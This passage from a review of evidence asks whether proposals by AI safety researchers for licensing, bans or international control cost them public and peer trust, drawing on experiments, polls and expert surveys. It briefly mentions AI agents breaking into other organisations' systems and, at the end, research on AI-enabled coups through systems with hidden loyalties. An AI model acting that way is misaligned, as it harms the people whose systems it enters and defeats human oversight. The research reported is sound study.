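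The mediation analysis is less reliable than the main comparison because the study randomized which op-ed people read but not what they thought of Wilson's motives. A reader who disliked him for an unrelated reason might have rated him lower on both motive and credibility, and the analysis would wrongly treat the motive rating as a cause of the credibility rating. Beall and colleagues also measured each motive with only one question.

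In an experiment, Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to think that most climate scientists want to inform the public, and others to think that most want to persuade it. People who expected persuasion trusted a persuasive message more than people who expected information did. This gives some support to the argument from candour, because it suggests that advocacy damages trust more when people don't expect it.

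### Protest and arrest

Experiments published in 2026 found that scientists lost more credibility when they went beyond recommending a policy. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues showed Americans the profiles of two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not, and asked them to rate both. In the first study, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist explained research to the public as a neutral expert. The activist scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the other scientist 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Participants also rated the activist as slightly more hypocritical. They rated the two as equally moral and agreed with both to about the same extent.

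The second study, with 636 participants, compared a scientist who taught, did research and organised lectures with one whom police had recently arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas. The gap between the two was much wider than in the first study.

| Rating | Scientist who broke the law in protest | Scientist who was not an activist | Difference in standard deviations |
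|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Benevolence (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 6.07 | 0.67 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |

The last row is the best experimental evidence here that one scientist's conduct can reduce trust in colleagues, although Kotcher's team had found no such effect from a Facebook post. In the last row's study, trust in the field dropped from 5.32 to 4.76 among participants who did not call themselves activists and hardly changed among those who did. Left-leaning participants and those who already trusted science also reacted less, so the scientists lost the most trust among the people they most needed to convince.

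Some earlier experiments had found no harm from activism. Thürmer and colleagues say this is because those experiments compared activists with scientists who were also taking a public stand. Their second study reused an earlier description of a law-breaking scientist, and participants rated that scientist about as highly as people had before. The loss appeared only when they compared those ratings with ratings of a scientist who was not an activist. This criticism does not apply to the experiments by Kotcher and Beall, which both included a version that only gave information.

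Thürmer and colleagues' figures may overstate how much trust a scientist loses by proposing a policy. Each participant rated both scientists one after the other, which draws attention to the contrast. In the first study, the activist also said that research and politics were closely aligned in their work, so participants may have rated the activist lower for that admission rather than for the rallies. The second study combined a demand for drastic action with an arrest, so it shows how people respond when a scientist breaks the law for a cause. An AI researcher who drafts a treaty is doing something much milder, although one who advocates a pivotal act is arguably proposing something worse.

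### When the scientist has something to gain

Unlike Dr Wilson, who had nothing obvious to gain from flu shots, the scientists in a study by Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, could have something to gain from their claims. The team gave 439 American students, and then 199 adults from a more representative panel, a list of unfamiliar scientific claims, including one that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, and others came with a criticism of the research or the researcher. For the foot-powder claim, the conflict of interest was that the researcher had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years.

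People rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each claim on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues calculated how far each criticism moved these ratings from the average when the claim was shown alone.

| Criticism | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher invented data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The researcher invented data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
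| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Colleagues think the researcher sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| The researcher's degree came from a poor university | −0.07 | −0.07 |

A conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as fraud did, since the top four rows did not differ significantly in either group. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected attacks on the evidence to do the most damage, but the pattern they found in the first group appeared again in the second.

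Competence does matter in other settings. *'Follow the science'* describes a British and American experiment in which people chose between scientists with different combinations of qualities. Describing a scientist's work as high quality rather than low quality raised trust by 27 percentage points, twice the effect of describing the scientist as in touch with ordinary people. This experiment measured trust in a person, while the other measured belief in a claim. Saying that colleagues find a scientist sloppy may also be weaker than saying outright that the scientist's work is poor.

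Barnes and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to AI companies. A consultant who praises a client's foot powder has an obvious motive to exaggerate, but the head of an AI company who says that AI might kill everyone is disparaging the company's own product. That warning looks self-serving only to listeners who think it advertises the product's power or will lead to rules that shut out rivals. Critics such as Dave Karpf make that argument, and the experiment suggests that listeners who accept it will discount both the warning and the proposed rules.

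Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested advocacy for regulation more directly. A scientist spoke about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that some researchers suspect of harming health, and recommended either stronger or weaker regulation. Among 482 Americans, trust in the scientist was 1.46 points higher on a seven-point scale when the scientist recommended stronger rather than weaker regulation. This very large difference runs against the idea that people distrust anyone who asks for more control. But no version of the scientist was neutral on regulation, so the gap may be mostly a penalty for wanting to relax the rules on a suspect chemical, which could look like a favour to industry. The participants were also younger and more liberal than the American public.

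Elliott and colleagues varied whether the scientist mentioned a personal priority, either economic growth or public health. Mentioning one never raised trust. In a companion experiment with 494 people, where the scientist only assessed the evidence, ratings usually fell when the conclusion suited the stated priority and usually held steady when it did not, as expected if people infer a scientist's motives.

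Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment but found neither a penalty for disclosing values nor a bonus for sharing the audience's values. The scientist's conclusion did affect trust. The earlier study is therefore a poor basis for telling AI researchers to hide their political opinions, or that being open about them will earn trust.

### Doubting the problem instead of the person

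All of these experiments measured belief in a scientist or in a scientist's claims. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, asked whether a disliked remedy makes people doubt the problem. Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Three of their four studies concerned the environment. Some of the four measured existing attitudes, and others varied the remedy. They concluded that Republicans' scepticism about environmental science comes partly from a clash between their values and the remedies usually discussed, such as government regulation.

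The fourth study reversed the politics, using the issue of violence by home intruders. According to Bangor Daily News (2014), liberals expressed much more concern about this violence when they read that gun control would reduce it than when they read that gun control would make it worse. The reaction therefore occurs across party lines and depends on whether the proposed remedy threatens a person's values.

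This is compatible with Kotcher's result, because a conservative who reads that climate change requires limits on coal may decide that the climate is not changing much and still think no worse of the scientist. An experiment that measured only credibility would miss that change in belief. If people doubt the danger of AI because they dislike a worldwide ban, another advocate with a spotless reputation will not help much, but proposing a different remedy might.

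### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments varied what an AI researcher proposes. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a medical researcher's account of why they were developing AI for diagnosis. Readers who found the researcher benevolent became more absorbed in the story and identified more with its author. The paper advises scientists to talk about altruistic motives more than credentials or ambition. This agrees with Beall and colleagues' analysis, in which serving the public was also important, but the researcher in the story was building a useful tool rather than asking the state to stop others from building one.

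The evidence on compulsory rules, the closest parallel to a licence or a ban, suggests that readers' reactions depend on who has to obey. Readers marked Wilson down for a rule that would apply to all of them, but not for limits on coal plants or coastal development. Elliott and colleagues' participants strongly preferred the scientist who wanted tighter rules for a chemical. A licensing regime for frontier models would bind a few large companies, and hardly anybody owns enough advanced chips to fall under the monitoring in MIRI's proposed ban. The public might therefore mind such proposals less than a vaccine mandate, though that could change if people came to believe the rules would take away AI tools they use every day.

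The experiments do not test scientists who would gain power from the policies they argue for. Dr Wilson would not have run the vaccination programme or decided who was exempt, and the professor in the Dutch study would not have become the inspector of gardens. The researchers with conflicts of interest in Barnes and colleagues' study stood to gain money, not authority. The experiments therefore cannot test Richard Ngo's prediction about resistance to power-seeking. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from research cited by Thürmer and colleagues, suggesting that scientists fare better as honest brokers of information than as "epistocrats", who present their knowledge as grounds for settling political decisions. A safety researcher who proposes that experts should judge which models the world may have is close to being an epistocrat.

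The experiments also provide little evidence about audiences other than the public. In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) analysed interviews with 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists who worried about seeming biased mainly feared losing the trust of their peers, who judge their work and can support or derail their careers. An AI researcher could keep the public's trust but lose that of the colleagues who review their papers. Legislators and foreign officials might react differently from both groups, because the proposals would require them to give up or share some of their power.

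A small loss of trust may not change what people do. Participants in Thürmer and colleagues' second study said they were less inclined to act after reading about the arrested scientist, with an average of 6.31 out of 10 against 6.99. But *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports experiments in which trust in scientists did not affect people's intentions to look after their health. In the Dutch study, the advocate gained credibility, but readers were no more inclined to dig up their tiles.

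Finally, each of these experiments measured reactions to one or two short texts by strangers, usually within minutes and without a response from opponents. AI researchers make their proposals repeatedly, to people who also hear from critics. Those critics can say who would profit from a licence or sit on the body that grants it, and Barnes and colleagues' participants found that kind of accusation about as damaging as proof that the research was flawed.

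## What surveys show about public trust and public support

Dr Wilson was fictional, so readers in those experiments had no earlier opinion of him. Real AI scientists and executives have reputations, and since 2023 pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about them. Pollsters have also asked about measures to restrain AI, but they have hardly ever asked the same people about both a proposal and the person who made it. As a result, much more is known about trust and about support than about how one affects the other.

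### Trust in AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, compared attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed a randomly recruited, nationally representative panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025. The questions covered five factors: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction (whether scientists catch and admit mistakes) and benefit to society. Overall, respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than either of the other groups. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to one part of prudence, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

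The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports answers from an early round of the panel. Between 767 and 779 people rated each group, with climate scientists rated in November 2023 and the other two groups in February 2024. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

| Statement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
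| They are competent | 49% | 68% | 62% |
| They are trustworthy | 28% | 55% | 54% |
| They share my values | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| They give the public unbiased conclusions | 23% | 43% | 47% |
| Their findings have benefited the country | 41% | 64% | 50% |
| Their work creates unintended consequences | 59% | 35% | 40% |
| They cut corners to get grants and publish | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| They feel superior to others | 35% | 39% | 28% |

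More than half of the trustworthiness gap between AI scientists and scientists in general comes from people who neither agreed nor disagreed that they are trustworthy. For AI scientists, 45% gave this answer, compared with 30% for scientists in general, and only 27% disagreed. On arrogance, the trait in the table closest to wanting power over others, AI scientists were rated about as well as scientists in general, though worse than climate scientists. They were rated worst on the possible consequences of their work.

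In a separate question in February 2024, all 1,555 respondents said how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". Only 12% trusted AI scientists "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 36% for scientists in general and 5% for business leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that views of AI scientists did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life.

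The phrase "scientists working on artificial intelligence" covers both people who build AI and people who warn about it. A respondent who blames these scientists for unintended consequences might blame safety researchers too, or might think safety researchers were right, and the survey answers do not distinguish these views.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Respondents trusted AI researchers at universities most for guidance on AI safety, and international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits also ranked highly. One in five trusted nobody. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do, company executives and engineers were trusted as much as the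 university and non-profit researchers.

This ranking is consistent with the Annenberg figures, since a person can trust university researchers more than anyone else on a list and still not trust them much. It suggests that people judge AI researchers partly by their employer, as they would if they inferred motives from what a speaker stands to gain. But an AI researcher at a non-profit may not work on safety, and the interviews took place before the companies' 2026 proposals.

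### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

Executives have much less trust to lose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults interviewed in late September had "not so much" trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all. Only 3% had a lot. In August, Euronews (2026) reported that wariness of AI extended to the people building it, citing a poll by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent industry leaders. That poll covers only young adults, as all respondents were aged 18 to 34, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*.

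The distrust long predates the companies' call for a slowdown in September 2026. Three years earlier, 82% of voters in a YouGov poll did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, then a new think tank, sponsored the poll. The question concerned self-regulation, so respondents could have said no even if they thought the executives were honest. In a longer Gallup series (2026), the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels. That question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets.

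When trust starts this low, damage is hard to detect. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in AI company leaders, so no proposal could lower their answer further. An executive who asked for more power might reinforce their distrust without changing the percentages.

People may not hold these opinions firmly. On 6 May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult gave 1,048 American adults a list of statements about AI companies and asked which they agreed with. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% chose neither statement. When Quinnipiac instead asked people to pick a level of trust, nearly everybody did, but people usually answer such questions even when they have barely thought about the subject.

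Morning Consult also asks whether people trust particular brands. In March and April 2026, 73% of Americans didn't know or had no opinion about Anthropic, whose chief executive has been central to much of the argument about motives. Even for OpenAI, the figure was 44%. Fewer people still are likely to have a view of the staff of a small safety institute. The public has probably never heard of most individual safety researchers, and so neither trusts nor distrusts them.

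British opinion of AI companies is also unfavourable. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons do not like the largest AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

These results may not hold elsewhere. Laughlin compares 28 countries by net trust in ChatGPT, meaning the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it. The figure was 18 points in the United States and 11 in Britain, but 73 in India and 80 in Nigeria. These figures measure trust in a product, not in the people who want to restrict it. Still, Indian and Nigerian officials who hear a proposal from an AI company answer to people who think much more highly of the industry's best-known product than Americans or Britons do.

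### The growing difference between the parties

In a study published in June 2025, Dror Walter and colleagues found that political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists or scientists in general. Walter concluded that AI had "not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". This is evidence against the forecast that any prominent issue will split American trust by party, though it may only show that the split hadn't happened yet.

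Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies have since diverged. In the annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Laughlin found a similar pattern across ten AI brands. Democrats' average net trust fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The April gap was the widest in the series.

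Democrats and Republicans have also diverged on the pace of AI. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the figures were 82% and 59%, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. The October figures cover only registered voters, who tend to be more partisan than other adults, but this is unlikely to explain so large a change.

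Democrats' distrust of AI companies grew before September 2026, so the companies' call for a slowdown cannot have started it. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation. Axios points out that the shift came after the White House changed hands, and the new administration favoured rapid AI development. Nobody has published a comparable survey series for safety researchers. There is good evidence that AI companies have become a partisan subject, but the evidence about AI scientists is older and suggests that they have not.

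### Support for slowing or stopping AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. In each poll, a majority thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down. The majorities ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Poll | People interviewed | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
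| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
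| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down AI research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |

Quinnipiac and CBS asked almost the same question within ten days of each other, yet their results differ by 22 points. In the Quinnipiac question, companies would stop or slow down only until somebody could evaluate the safety of their systems, so people who wanted things to continue as usual had to say in effect that safety checks could wait. The CBS question gave no reason to slow down and no end point. Quinnipiac also specified "powerful" systems, whereas CBS asked about AI research in general. The polls also differed widely on the most drastic answer, with 30% wanting to stop in Quinnipiac's and 12% in CBS's. CBS News' headline in *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

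People may say that AI is moving too fast without wanting any authority to slow it down. Two other results concern policy more directly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. AP-NORC's poll, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Hardly anyone would call human control of AI unimportant, so the AP-NORC result shows how much people care about that aim but little about which restrictions they would accept to achieve it.

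The Future of Life Institute's poll asked directly about the drastic options. Interviewers first described "superhuman AI", in effect superintelligence, and said that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette reports that 64% of adults then said nobody should develop it, either ever (30%) or until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

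That 64% held a view close to the institute's own call for a prohibition, so the institute, which sponsored the survey, had an interest in the result. It mentioned benefits in its description, but it also told respondents that superhuman AI might follow human-level AI within weeks, which many of them had probably never considered.

The same respondents also rated several approaches to developing advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe. At least a third must have supported both, which is consistent if they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. The answers of people who work in AI are harder to explain. Heavily regulated development was their most popular option, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

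People who agree with most statements in a survey may have no settled opinion on any of them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, raised this problem in 2023, when it repeated a YouGov question about pausing some AI research. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, which might have nudged them towards agreeing. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. It warned that, on a subject so new to most people, such questions might record "pseudo-opinions".

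The polls are good evidence of widespread unease and of support for making companies pass some outside test. They are weaker evidence of support for a worldwide ban with inspectors, sanctions and a limit on private ownership of chips, because none of these pollsters described those parts of the plan.

### Who should hold the authority

People who want AI restrained still have to decide whom they trust to do it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the three most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The companies came fourth. This is encouraging for advocates of an international monopoly, particularly supporters of Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC. But respondents who chose an international body from a list did not necessarily support outlawing all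 rival projects.

That poll also asked the closest thing to a licensing question in these surveys. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was among the three most popular approaches in every party group, and independents liked it best. Anderljung and colleagues use the same comparison for their licence to release a model. Regulating AI like software, a far lighter approach, was also in the top three. The 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had asked about a federal agency to regulate AI, which 56% of voters supported and 14% did not.

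People want regulators to be in charge of AI but doubt that they can do it well. *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI, more than the 59% who doubted that companies could develop it responsibly. When Morning Consult asked about trust in different groups to use AI responsibly, distrust exceeded trust by 14 points for AI companies and by twice that for the federal government. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

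At least two explanations could reconcile these answers. Respondents may think that a government has the right to decide about AI, however poorly it performs, because voters can replace it, whereas nobody elected the companies. In that case, a licensing regime would start with some legitimacy. Or respondents may have pictured an ideal agency when they answered one question and the present administration when they answered the other. Much of the support for a licensing regime could then disappear once people learned who would run it.

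Many people also dislike concentrated power itself. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 65% said that "concentration of power in whoever creates technology" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of human extinction. Among those who knew most about AI, the figure for concentrated power was 75%. The phrase refers to developers, so agreeing with it supports taking power away from them and is consistent with supporting a ban. Nobody asked whether a licensing agency or a world body might also hold too much power. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. If those worries extend to whoever controls the only permitted project, proponents of an international monopoly would have to address them.

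People also don't seem content to leave the matter to experts. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September on a survey in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. As the title indicates, they also wanted a say in how it develops. A slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves would not give them that say.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

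Critics charge that company leaders' warnings about AI are self-serving. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) gives a version of this charge, saying that calling AI immensely powerful or dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Axios thinks this helps the companies raise money but frightens their customers. It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively.

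A pollster could test the idea by asking whether company leaders who warn about AI mean what they say. The closest question is in Morning Consult's list from May 2026, where 13% agreed that AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products" and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. People who did not choose a statement had not necessarily rejected it, so the result does not show that 87% think the companies are insincere.

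A third of respondents agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", which was one of the three most common complaints on that list. This result conflicts with the critics' account. Morning Consult did not offer the opposite complaint, that companies exaggerate the danger, so the survey cannot show how many people would have chosen it. Some respondents might have chosen both, for instance if they believed that executives talk up extinction to avoid discussing lost jobs.

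YouGov asked Americans about AI leaders again on 13 November 2026, with the question "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). The question combines competence, honesty and good intentions in a single rating, so someone who thinks an executive is brilliant but greedy could give the same answer as someone who thinks the executive is honest but careless. To find out whether a proposal makes its author look self-serving, a pollster would have to ask about motive separately, and ask about researchers as well as executives.

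### How trust and support go together

Many people who distrust AI company leaders still share the fears those leaders have warned about. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% distrusted the leaders and supported independent safety standards that would bind them.

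In the Future of Life Institute's poll, too, support for drastic measures evidently did not depend on trusting the field that proposes them. People who wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed until it is safe were the most likely to trust nobody for guidance on AI safety, although they could have chosen university or non-profit researchers. People who wanted development to go ahead were more inclined to let technology companies decide.

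*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust predicts support for restricting AI, using data from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support restrictions, both mild ones such as slowing AI down and strong ones such as banning some advanced systems. Those who trusted AI companies or AI itself more were less likely to support restrictions. People who saw greater risks in AI supported restrictions more.

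The result makes sense if people consider who would gain or lose power from a measure. A ban moves decisions from companies to governments, so it should appeal to people who trust governments and distrust companies. Pacing would leave more decisions with the companies, so distrust of them might reduce support instead of raising it. The AIMS survey could not test this because it was done three years before the companies called for pacing.

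By 2026, the differences between the parties matched only half of the AIMS pattern. Democrats trusted AI companies less than Republicans did and were more eager to slow AI down, as the AIMS results would predict. But Pew found that Democrats were also more sceptical that the government could regulate AI. Perhaps their fear of AI outweighed their doubts about a Republican administration. Comparing parties is also a crude way to study individuals, since the Democrats who distrust the government may not be the ones who want to slow AI down.

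The AIMS survey and most of these polls are cross-sectional, meaning that they question each person once. A cross-sectional poll can show that two things tend to occur together but not which came first. Suppose a poll found that people who had heard of the proposed ban trusted AI researchers less than people who had not. The poll could not show whether the proposal had lowered their trust or whether people who already distrusted AI researchers had followed the news more closely and so heard of the ban. Something else, such as losing work to AI, could also have made people both distrustful and attentive to the news.

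Asking an identically worded question before and after an event is a better test. Quinnipiac University Poll did this with a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 55% expected more harm. In late September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and executives had called for a slowdown, 53% did. The margin of error for the change between the two polls is almost 5 points, so they could have missed a small change but would have detected a large one.

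The overall share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly hardly changed either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September with different wording. YouGov found 71% in May, when it asked all adults a similar question, and 71% again in October among registered voters. These comparisons are less exact than Quinnipiac's. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* did report growing worry after a week of warnings in September.

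None of these questions measured trust in the people who gave the warnings. Quinnipiac's September poll included a question on trust in AI company leaders, but its March report has no such question for comparison. Overall figures can also stay steady while the parties move in opposite directions. This seems to have happened with worry about pace, which rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans between June and October. A fall in one party's trust in the executives who called for a slowdown could have gone unnoticed in the same way. There is even less evidence on academic and non-profit safety researchers, because no pollster asked about them both before and after September 2026.

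## What AI researchers and governance specialists think of central control

Most people who answer a poll about superintelligence have thought very little about it, but AI researchers can check a safety argument themselves, and governance specialists study who should control the technology. If power-concentrating proposals reduce peers' trust in safety researchers, the effect should show up in these two groups.

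### How worried researchers are

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round of a survey of people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its title describes their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey since 2016. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

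Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the survey answered two of four versions of the question about something like extinction, and that the versions got similar answers. The median was 5% on most versions and 10% on one, so one odd phrase is unlikely to have produced the result. But every version raised the possibility of something like extinction, and researchers who find that idea absurd may have been more likely to ignore the invitation. With a response rate of 15%, even a modest difference in who responded could matter.

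Even if the figures are right, they don't show what the worried researchers want done. Respondents in 2023 broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. More safety research doesn't take power from anyone, and a researcher could even support it in the hope that it will make a licensing regime or a ban unnecessary.

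Opinion on pace may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He takes this as a sign that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. Like the CBS News poll of the public, though, the figure combines support for slowing with support for stopping. Researchers who want a slower pace might also disagree about whether to leave the decision to each company, a regulator or a treaty.

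### Whom they would trust with authority

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked 524 machine-learning researchers, about 17% of those invited, which organisations they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The researchers generally trusted international and scientific organisations. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook.

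Judging by these answers, researchers would at first trust an international body more than a national project that the armed forces helped to run. The public had similar preferences six years later, when international scientific organisations were among the most popular decision-makers in the Future of Life Institute's poll. But people who trust an organisation to shape AI may not want it to have a monopoly, and the researchers answered before anyone had proposed MAGIC or a ban enforced by tracking chips.

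A more recent study shows why specialists might hesitate over central control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the following five years. The five they judged most severe included "competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, which central control might reduce, and "power centralization", which it might increase.

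The experts gave racing an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to institutions on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than extinction, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts surveys.

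Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts about a future in which organisations and governments adopt pragmatic measures against AI risks. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from racing then fell below 10%, but their estimate for centralised power did not. They seem to have expected these measures to reduce the risk from a race more than the risk from concentrated power. This counts somewhat against drastic centralisation, because it suggests that milder measures can make a race safer. But the panel was not a random sample of specialists, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts.

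The panel gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen, so holding a group responsible does not imply trusting it. A factory is responsible for its own pollution under this definition, but few people would want it to write the pollution laws. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, which leaves the most responsible parties with weaker incentives to act.

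People closer to the technology expressed the same fear. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most frequent concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. Some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

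Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use, out of public view. If they are right, power over AI will become more concentrated even if no safety proposal succeeds. A licensing regime or an international project should then be compared with a world in which power is already concentrated in a few companies that hold the best systems privately. The academics among the 25 were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers were, and people who doubt that AI will suddenly improve very quickly have less reason to accept emergency controls.

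### One project or several

People who accept that AI could escape human control still disagree about whether a single project should build it. Researchers within the field have made much of the case against a single project, particularly those at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three conditions that could help a small group seize power. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, somebody could build hidden loyalties into them, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful AI abilities. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse, and obedient machines would remove that obstacle.

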